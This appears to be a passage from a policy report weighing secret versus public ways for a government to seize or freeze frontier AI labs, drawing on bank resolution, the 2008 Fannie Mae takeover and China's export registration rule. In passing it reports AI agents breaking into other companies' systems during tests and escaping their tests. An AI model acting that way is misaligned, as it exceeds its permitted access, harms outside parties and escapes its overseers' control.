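This is real evidence against the mechanism, but it is weaker than it looks. Anthropic's list combined new offers with work it was already doing, and the company needed the government's permission to sell its best models again. After a takeover, the owners would have no such reward for cooperating. Compulsion probably also explains part of the change. "Companies will not screw with the White House," a person familiar with the matter told Axios in June. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, written for a Chinese business newspaper, Gao (2026) reported that Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said companies have no real room to refuse once the White House decides a model is a security risk. Labs can disclose more out of fear while trusting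 officials less, and outsiders can't see what the labs leave out.

Amazon's role could also have damaged trust between companies. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud suppliers. A lab that expects its partners to report on it might let them test less, though there is no public sign of that so far. Anthropic responded by inviting Amazon, Microsoft and Google to help write a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is.

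### The testing framework that the public can't read

Trump's June 2 order gave agencies until August 1 to write the terms for voluntary testing. They met the deadline but didn't publish the terms. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the framework is supposed to set rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and insider threats while the government has access to a lab's unreleased model, and to specify which "trusted partners" get early access.

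White House staff went through the document with industry on August 4. AI Now Institute names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies allowed to see it. Stan (2026) says in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that smaller and open-source developers were largely left out. Gao reports that officials told the companies they wouldn't test open-weight models under the framework for now. The talks came just after OpenAI and Anthropic had confirmed that their AI agents broke into other companies' systems during tests. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, described the result of the talks as secret safety measures.

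The White House has defended its silence only briefly. An official told Axios that the fact that things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", and said the administration was talking to many more companies than the three biggest labs. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes that the executive order doesn't require publication. Officials could reasonably add that a published test is easier to cheat on. But the order already classifies the tests of hacking ability and the threshold that determines which models are covered, so the government could probably publish the rest without revealing either.

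On September 9, a coalition of more than 25 groups from the left and right asked for the framework's release. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepted that there might be legitimate reasons to withhold parts of it. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, fears that a president could secretly give one political party early access before an election and deny it to the other. In June, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the more conservative Foundation for American Innovation, had argued that the voluntary program was really compulsory preapproval. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

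The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders couldn't tell whether it stops labs from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain has a direct interest in the answer because its AI Security Institute helped Anthropic test Fable's safeguards before the release.

In this case, officials showed the document to the leading labs and kept it from almost everyone else. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Officials planning a surprise takeover would hide it from the labs too, so this episode is poor evidence about how labs respond to secrecy. It is better evidence about outsiders, who have objected across party lines to secret rules for a voluntary program and would presumably object more to a secret takeover plan.

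Outsiders can't check whether the framework lets testers pass what they learn to officials who might be planning a takeover. This missing detail matters a great deal for the disclosure mechanism. If the framework forbids such sharing, publishing the rule would reassure investors, staff and smaller developers with little downside.

### Who runs the testing center

Pilots had a similar reason to keep quiet in 1975, when the Federal Aviation Administration asked them to report their own mistakes. The agency could suspend their licenses, so many were reluctant to confess. The following year NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports and removing the names. AI testing, by contrast, has been moving closer to the people who decide what happens to the labs.

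In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to lead the testing center, CAISI. During onboarding, it replaced Burns with Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official. The department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Fall resigned after about three months, and the head of the center's parent agency became acting director, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Officials also told the center to pause public reports on the models it reviews while they carried out the June order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

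In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center. A White House official blamed coordination problems. On November 8, PBS News described the informal reporting to a White House office. By then the center still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

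The White House's explanation is plausible. Several agencies had improvised the Fable decision, and putting the testers closer to the decision makers could prevent similar confusion. It would also allow a worrying test result to lead to an order more quickly, so a lab that feared a takeover would have more reason to be careful about what it told the testers, even if nobody in the White House had ever discussed one.

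### Whether the researchers would stay

OpenAI's staff have already faced one surprise change of leadership. On November 17, 2023, the company's board dismissed Sam Altman without warning them. The board had the legal power to do this, but within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back in less than a week.

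That example may exaggerate the danger, though a government would be unwise to ignore it. The employees had a rich company ready to hire all of them, and many stood to make money from a planned share sale that the crisis endangered. They also never had to carry out their threat. If every frontier lab were merged overnight, researchers would have fewer places to go, though they could still join a start-up, move abroad or stop working on AI.

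Ordinary acquisitions give a more moderate estimate of how many researchers would leave. J. Daniel Kim of the Wharton School studied American high-tech start-ups and found that 33% of acquired workers left within a year, compared with 12% of similar people the buyers had hired in the usual way. The acquired workers probably left more often because they hadn't chosen their new employer. A merged lab with 2,000 researchers would lose about 660 in the first year at the higher rate and 240 at the lower one. The deals Kim studied were mostly friendly, so the losses after a hostile one could be larger.

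Some nationalized operations have kept running after losing their foreign staff, and others have nearly stopped. When Iran took over its oil industry in 1951, it asked the British staff of the Abadan refinery to stay on under the new national company. Almost all refused, and the last of them left that October. The refinery nearly stopped, although a British boycott of Iranian oil did much of the damage. At Suez, most of the foreign pilots walked out together in September 1956, but Egypt kept the ships moving with its own pilots and new recruits. A merged lab looks more like Abadan, because a government could train more pilots in months but would struggle to replace the few dozen people who understand how a particular frontier model was trained.

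AI workers' open letters suggest that many of them care more about what the government would do with the models than about government control itself. In 2018, around 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. In 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of leading labs supported a California bill to regulate their own industry. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI publicly backed Anthropic's limits on military use. None of these letters was about a takeover, and signing one is much easier than quitting. A government that seized the labs to make them safer might therefore keep people who would leave if it wanted weapons, but it would have to convince them of its purpose after hiding the plan from them.

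Some researchers might be forced to leave. The June order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, and requiring security clearances at a merged lab would shut out many of the same people. Officials also couldn't clear anyone before a surprise takeover without revealing the plan.

### What the public would accept

Americans want more control over AI but doubt that their government can provide it. In a Pew Research Center report from April 2025, 58% of adults worried more that the government wouldn't go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. Yet 62% had little or no confidence that it would regulate AI effectively, and 59% felt the same about companies developing AI responsibly. In a Gallup survey later that year, 80% wanted rules for AI safety even if the rules slowed development.

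Those surveys are older than Mythos, the Fable order and the agents that escaped their tests. Neither asked about nationalization, so support for a takeover could be strong or very weak. Someone who distrusts both the companies and the government might want public ownership, tighter rules or fewer data centers. A useful poll would describe the same takeover to two groups, tell only one of them that officials had planned it in secret, and compare the answers.

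### An open fight can destroy trust too

Supporters of surprise can reply that openness does damage too. If Congress spent a year debating whether to seize the labs, lab managers would spend that year hiring lawyers, researchers would look for other jobs, and every request from a government tester would look like preparation for a seizure. Britain negotiated with British Steel's owner for more than two years and still ended up in a legal dispute. Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon began with a public ultimatum and has produced months of bitterness. A quick takeover might do all its damage in a week and let everyone start repairing relations.

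This is a good objection to a slow and hostile process, but the uncertainty a surprise takeover creates would last more than a week for outsiders. A debate at least ends with a vote, after which labs know the rules, whereas a foreign government or start-up that has watched one surprise takeover doesn't know when the next will come. The evidence so far can't show how much this matters. The Fable order came with little warning but ended in under three weeks, while the Pentagon's action was public but went much further, so comparing them can't separate the effect of secrecy from that of severity.

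To separate the effect of surprise from that of hostility, researchers would need to compare measures of similar severity, some announced and some not, using a record of what labs volunteered before and after each. The most useful figure would probably be how often testers find a serious problem that the lab hadn't reported. If hostility does the damage, openness should decline gradually during the argument, mainly at the company under attack. If surprise does, openness should drop suddenly, at other labs too, because they would have learned that they might be next.

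If labs become more open after officials publish their rules, the secrecy was probably hurting trust. If they stay guarded, they may simply dislike what the government wants. The testing center is the obvious place to collect data on this, but it has stopped publishing its research.

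## Public powers with undisclosed timing

A government can publicly pass a law for consolidating AI labs that states in what circumstances officials may use it and what the owners would receive, and keep only the date of the takeover secret. The American railroads were subject to a law like this for more than a year before Wilson took them over in 1917. Thompson and Scarry could both accept such a law with conditions. Bank regulators have the most practice with this approach.

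### How regulators close a failing bank

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, takes over failed banks under public laws that specify what triggers a takeover. For example, once a bank's tangible equity falls to 2% of its assets, regulators generally have 90 days to place it in receivership or conservatorship. Regulators keep the date secret because depositors who knew it might rush to withdraw their money.

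Before regulators close a failing bank, FDIC staff quietly study its books and invite other banks to bid for it under confidentiality agreements. Regulators usually close the bank on a Friday after business hours. Officials secure the records over the weekend, and the branches often reopen on Monday under a new owner's name. A national bank can sue only after the closure, and it has 30 days to ask a judge to remove the receiver.

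The order in which people are paid after a bank fails is known beforehand. The FDIC covers each depositor up to $250,000. Proceeds from the bank's assets pay the receiver's costs first, then depositors, other creditors and finally shareholders, who usually get nothing. No such order is set for an AI lab's investors, so they would have to guess what a takeover would cost them, and some would assume the worst.

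The largest banks also must write resolution plans, or "living wills", which explain how officials could wind them down in a crisis. They publish a summary, and regulators keep the rest confidential. A similar law for frontier labs could require each one to list where it keeps its weights, who holds the keys and which hospitals or agencies depend on its models. Every lab would file on the same schedule, so the request would not reveal when a consolidation was planned.

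The system works less well under pressure. Silicon Valley Bank announced a large loss on March 8, 2023, and the next day its customers tried to withdraw $42 billion. Regulators closed the bank on Friday morning instead of waiting until the evening. On Sunday the government promised to protect all its depositors, even those with far more than the $250,000 limit. Published rules about losses are less reassuring if officials may change them at short notice.

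AI labs would also be harder to judge than banks. An accounting ratio can trigger the takeover of a bank, but the trigger for a lab would probably be a disputed test result. A government might also want to take over a lab because it was succeeding, unlike the FDIC, which takes over failing banks.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

In the summer of 2008, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac owned or guaranteed more than $5 trillion of mortgages, about half of all American home loans. Congress had chartered both companies, but private shareholders owned them. Their regulator already had the power to take control of them but couldn't use it in practice because it had no money to run them afterward, according to *September 2008*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report.

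On July 13, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson asked Congress for a stronger regulator and for temporary authority to invest in the companies without a fixed limit. *Rescuing the Mortgage Giants* (Jester, Kabaker and colleagues, 2018), an account by former Treasury officials, describes the dilemma that Paulson called a "catch-22". Asking for the power might convince investors that the companies were weak, and if Congress then refused, the markets would collapse. Paulson hoped the power would be so large that he would never need it, and he told the Senate that if investors knew the government had a "bazooka", it might not have to take it out.

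Congress passed the law on July 30, 17 days after the request. The companies still had enough allies in Congress to get a clause added that required their consent to any government investment, which Jester and colleagues call a serious constraint. Paulson's authority was due to expire at the end of 2009, and he used it 39 days after the vote.

#### How investors reacted

Between July 8 and July 15, Fannie Mae's shares fell from $17.51 to $7.02, and Freddie Mac's lost 61%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in Conservatorship*. Paulson's request came near the end of that week, so it can't have caused the whole fall.

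The new law didn't restore confidence. Paulson (2010) recalls in *On the Brink* that Standard & Poor's downgraded both companies' preferred stock twice in August. Investors shied away from the companies' debt auctions, which made borrowing more expensive, and by the end of the month neither company could raise new capital from shareholders. On September 3, Fannie Mae's shares were at $7.32, down from $66 a year earlier.

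Falling house prices explain much of this, since both companies were losing billions. But the law gave investors another reason to stay away. The Treasury could now buy shares that ranked ahead of theirs, and the new regulator could liquidate the companies, so anyone who invested in August risked losing their money in September. Because these powers were public, they may have brought the takeover closer by scaring off private money, though nobody can say how much of the August damage they caused.

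#### The takeover itself

Officials kept the date secret. On September 4, Paulson told President Bush that they would take the companies "by surprise". He wrote that he had to ambush them because they would otherwise turn to their allies in Congress or to the courts, and the delay would cause a panic. Teams of lawyers, bank examiners and computer specialists were ready to secure the offices, trading floors and records, and Paulson had already chosen new chief executives.

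The regulator summoned both companies' leaders to meetings on Friday, September 5. The first began just before 4 p.m. so that the stock market would be closed when it ended. Paulson entered through the parking garage to avoid reporters, but Ben Bernanke, chairman of the Federal Reserve, used the front door, and a Wall Street Journal reporter saw him. By Paulson's account, the plan had stayed secret for several weeks, but news of the meetings leaked almost at once. Both boards gave in, and the takeover was public by Sunday.

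Executives at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had little idea the takeover was coming, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Crossing Wall Street's *The Fannie and Freddie Take Over*. The date surprised them even though the law was public and investors had been on alert for weeks.

The law's published conditions nearly stopped the takeover. The regulator could act only if the companies were badly short of capital or operating unsafely. On August 25, the Treasury learned that the regulator's examiners had just told both companies in writing that their capital was adequate. The Treasury's top lawyer agreed that a takeover would be "suicide" if those findings came out in court. Examiners from other agencies helped document much larger losses, and the regulator's staff changed their assessment.

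The conditions forced officials to produce evidence, as intended. But Paulson had already decided on the takeover when he sought that evidence, and he pressed the regulator's director, a friend of Bush's, by asking whether he wanted to ruin his "friend's presidency". The people who test AI models could face similar pressure, especially if they work for the White House.

#### What happened afterward

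The government eventually put $191 billion into Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Paulson had described the takeover as a "time-out" and put off the question of what should replace the two companies. Frame and Tracy point out in *After the bust, the long road to housing finance reform* that Congress still hadn't answered it eleven years later. A law that lets officials take over AI labs would need to specify how the takeover ends.

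The takeover also warned other companies. In *Mark Zandi on Financial Shock to Financial Panic*, Zandi argues that it probably started the panic of 2008, because investors in other financial firms saw that shareholders could lose almost everything. Lehman Brothers collapsed about a week later, though it had serious problems of its own. If officials took over one AI lab and planned to take the others later, the first takeover would warn those labs much more clearly than any law.

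Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were fairly easy to take over because they depended on the government's support and couldn't hide $5 trillion of mortgages abroad. Investors who took the July law as a warning could only sell their shares or stop lending. Given a similar warning, a frontier lab's managers could copy the weights.

### Freeze orders that expire unless ratified

Judges sometimes act without warning to stop people from moving property. An American federal court can issue a temporary restraining order without telling the other side, but the order expires after at most 14 days unless the judge extends it. In England, someone who asks for a freezing order without notice has to tell the judge about facts that weaken their own case, and normally has to promise compensation if the order turns out to be wrong.

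A freeze order for AI labs could work in a similar way:

1. Congress passes a law that defines the emergency and the assets that officials may freeze.
2. When the emergency comes, an official signs the order and serves it on the labs and their cloud providers at the same moment.
3. The labs keep serving customers and paying staff, but they can't publish, sell, delete or move the weights.
4. Within two days, a judge reviews the evidence, in private if it is classified.
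5. After 14 days the freeze ends, unless Congress has voted to continue it.

Ending the freeze by default has a legal advantage in the United States. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one house of Congress overturn an executive decision. Since then, Congress has generally had to pass a new law to undo a president's action, and the president can veto it. If the freeze expires automatically, Congress can let it end without passing a law.

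Congress might also do nothing because it can't agree, even when the danger is real. The labs would then be free to move their weights. The law could reduce this risk by guaranteeing a vote in both houses before the deadline, so that opponents couldn't win just by delaying.

### Rules that take effect when announced

Governments that want to close a tax loophole face the same timing problem. If a finance minister announces in March that a loophole will close in July, taxpayers have four months to use it. Ministers therefore often make the change apply from the day of the announcement, even if the legislature won't pass it for months. A similar rule would have given the North Carolina landowners who rushed to develop their wetlands in 1999 much less reason to hurry.

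Britain can put some tax changes into effect immediately, but Parliament has to ratify them later. In 1912, Thomas Gibson Bowles, a former MP, won a case against the Bank of England, which had deducted income tax from his dividends before Parliament had passed that year's tax law. Parliament responded in 1913 with an act that gives some tax resolutions of the House of Commons the force of law for a limited time. Under the current version, a resolution generally lapses after seven months if Parliament hasn't passed the tax, and the government must refund the money.

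A bill to consolidate AI labs could, once passed, void any sale of a lab's main assets made after the day the bill was introduced, or require officials to deduct the loss from the owners' compensation. Lawyers would advise buyers against such purchases, so the rule would discourage sales before it became law.

Making the bill retroactive would do much less about publication, because a court can't undo a download. The U.S. Constitution also forbids punishing people for something that wasn't a crime when they did it. If Congress passed the bill in May, the government couldn't imprison anyone under it for publishing weights in March. Officials who wanted criminal penalties from the first day would need a law already in force, such as export controls.

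Some governments announce a rule before it takes effect, which gives companies time to avoid it. On October 9, 2025, China introduced three sets of controls on exports of rare earths and other materials. One applied immediately, but the other two didn't start until December 1, as White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* explains. Companies covered by the later rules had more than seven weeks to prepare or ship early.

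### China's interim registration rule

China used a milder form of the same idea for AI on October 16, 2026. The commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a list of exports that are banned or require permission. The public had until November 15 to comment. The Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) also required exporters to start registering immediately and to keep doing so until the final list takes effect.

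A company has to register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses the technology for use there, or comes under foreign control. It must report the technology's recipient, intended use and approximate price. The rule includes exports that were already under way on October 16, so companies couldn't avoid it by signing a contract just before that date. It doesn't cover technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. The controls on large models also wouldn't cover access through apps and programming interfaces, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

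Registration doesn't ban exports, and a commerce ministry spokesperson said its purpose was to learn about demand for them and guard against possible risks. By October 22, the AI companies DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and received permission to release models openly and license them abroad, according to an account linked to the state broadcaster and quoted in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026). China has also issued a much stricter order on goods with military uses, which took effect on publication and stopped shipments already in progress, according to Thomson Reuters' *China publishes decision adding 10 US entities to export control list*.

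The AI proposal surprised outsiders more than it surprised the companies. An opinion column in The Straits Times, *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), called it a surprise. But officials had been holding closed-door talks about restrictions since June with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The ministry also said it had consulted the main companies. On July 8, Shen (2026) reported in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that policy analysts thought a change in regulation might be close.

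Chinese labs therefore had about four months in which they could have rushed out models or moved technology abroad. Moonshot published Kimi K3 during that time, but Chinese labs had been publishing models regularly for years, so its release isn't good evidence of a rush. The labs also had little reason to hurry, since the ministry was planning near-automatic licenses for open-source releases.

The Chinese rule is useful mainly for making exports visible, and it was never meant to keep weights secret. It should reveal a sale or a foreign takeover before it happens, and a company that skips registration gives officials evidence of a breach.

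### What each design would stop

In the earlier worked example, publishing weights, moving assets abroad and rushing training contributed 5, 6 and 6 points of expected harm when labs had time for all three. A few more invented assumptions allow the same comparison here:

- While Congress debates a takeover law, labs are a fifth as likely to make each move as they would be before an actual takeover, because the law only makes one possible.
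- For a law that allows only a freeze, they are a tenth as likely, because the owners would keep their companies.
- The secret date has a 10% chance of leaking five days ahead.
- A freeze fails 10% of the time, and Congress then spends 90 days debating ownership.

| Design | Publishing | Assets abroad | Rushed training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open process, 7 days | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Secret plan | 2 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 6.8 |
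| Public power, secret date | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 3.9 |
| The same, with foreign transfers void from the day the bill appears | 1.5 | 0 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Freeze, then debate | 1 | 1.2 | 6.6 | 8.8 |
| Freeze that also pauses large training runs | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 3.4 |

An ordinary freeze scores worst because it doesn't stop training. A lab could spend the 90 days finishing its strongest model, even if it couldn't release it. Adding a pause on large training runs fixes most of this problem, but makes the freeze more expensive for the labs and harder to justify if the emergency turns out to be a false alarm.

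The zero for voiding foreign transfers is generous, because the rule might stop a lab from selling its assets to a foreign buyer but not from secretly copying its weights to a server abroad.

The seven-day process is also optimistic for the United States. Congress took 17 days to pass the 2008 law, even though markets were falling and the Treasury secretary was pleading for it. At that speed, labs would have time to publish and move assets, and the open process would score 11.

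The score for a public power with a secret date depends most on how labs react to the bill. This option beats the seven-day process only if labs are less than about 26% as likely to act as they would be before an actual takeover. If they treated the bill as a takeover announcement, the score would rise to 17.5, worse than anything in the table. Investors' behavior in 2008 is a reason to worry about this, though investors could sell shares in seconds and had little to lose.

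### Limits and replies

No order can recall published weights, so China's draft excludes technology that is already public. According to the state-linked account that Stan quotes, models with more than 2 trillion parameters could fall under the new controls. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, but Moonshot published it three months too early for the controls to apply.

A freeze also needs help from inside the lab. Officials can order a cloud provider to lock an account, but they may not know about a copy on a researcher's own drive. Anthropic carried out the June order itself, and a freeze would probably rely on the lab's engineers in the same way. Most of them would obey a lawful order, especially one they had practiced verifying, but a single engineer who refused would be enough to undermine the freeze.

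Supporters of complete secrecy can reply that a public bill gives up secrecy's main advantage, since copying weights takes minutes and Congress would debate for months. This is the best argument against the middle position. Two proposals in Congress already mention nationalization, but that only partly answers the argument, because an enacted law is a much more serious threat than a request for a study.

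Congress could lower the risk by getting custody rules working before it debates takeover powers. These rules could include the egress limits described earlier, under an outside inspector's control. Labs would have less reason to resist a rule against theft than a law about who owns them. With the controls already working when the debate began, a lab would find it harder to copy its weights abroad.

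Published conditions can also make hedging less attractive. In the earlier hedging example, a permanent hedge wasn't worthwhile if a lab put the chance of a takeover below 2.5% a year. A lab whose models were far below the law's danger threshold might reasonably put it at 1% and decide not to hedge. But a lab close to the threshold, which officials would care about most, would still hedge.

Critics can object that the president would still choose the day alone and might pick one shortly before an election. The law could require an independent body to confirm that its conditions had been met, but more people would then know the date. In 2008, the new regulator was supposed to provide that check, and the Treasury pressured it until it agreed.

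An open debate also lets the labs help write the law. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac won their consent clause when they were nearly insolvent. Frontier labs are richer, and members of Congress rely on them for technical advice, so the labs could probably win more. Some of their requests, like a fair price or a quick hearing, would be reasonable, but a right to refuse the takeover would defeat the law's purpose.

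### Safeguards for each design

| Design | Safeguards |
|---|---|
| Public power, secret date | Published conditions, independent confirmation that they are met, a formula for compensation, and a date when control ends unless Congress renews it |
| Freeze order | Review by a judge within days, automatic expiry, a guaranteed vote in Congress, compensation for a wrongful freeze, and no limits on talking to lawyers, reporters or legislators |
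| Rule effective from announcement | Exact wording published the same day, a deadline for passing the law, and release from the rule if it fails |
| Interim registration | A fixed end date, a deadline for officials to reply, and limits on who can see what companies report |

China's registration rule lacks the safeguard of a fixed end date. It runs until the final list takes effect, and the announcement gives no date for that, so a government could leave a temporary rule like this in place for years.

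The public power also needs funding, which the old regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac lacked. A merged AI lab would have to pay its researchers and electricity bill from the first day, so Congress would need to approve the money along with the legal authority.
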